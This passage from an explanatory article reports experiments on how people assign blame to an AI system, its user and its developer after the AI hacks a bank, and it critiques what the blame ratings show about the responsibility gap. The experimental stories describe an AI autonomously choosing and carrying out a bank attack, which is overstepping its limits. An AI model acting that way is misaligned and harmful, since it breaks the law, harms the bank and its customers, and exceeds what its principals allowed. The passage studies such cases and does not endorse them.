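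Participants put more blame on the AI when it chose the method, but choosing the goal as well made no significant difference. They also gave an AI that carried out an order to hack the bank a lower blame rating (47) than a person who carried out the same order (about 87). Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to refuse.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the analysis, added the AI's developer. In one version the developer found during testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway, and in the other the developer skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as an important cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

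Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans causally responsible when an AI acts autonomously. The results do suggest that the public won't excuse developers merely because a machine made the decision. But Matthias argued that blaming the makers of unpredictable machines would be *unjustified*, and the ratings are consistent with that claim. Nor do the ratings show that AI systems deserve blame. In the story participants read, the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously", so the study assumed much of what philosophers dispute. The researchers also warn that their findings may not extend to other settings or countries.

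The fifth experiment gives a reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to what people deserve. Another 160 participants read the same kind of story, but the AI had two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. He made the same request with the same knowledge of what would follow in both versions, so the two ratings cannot both be what he deserved.
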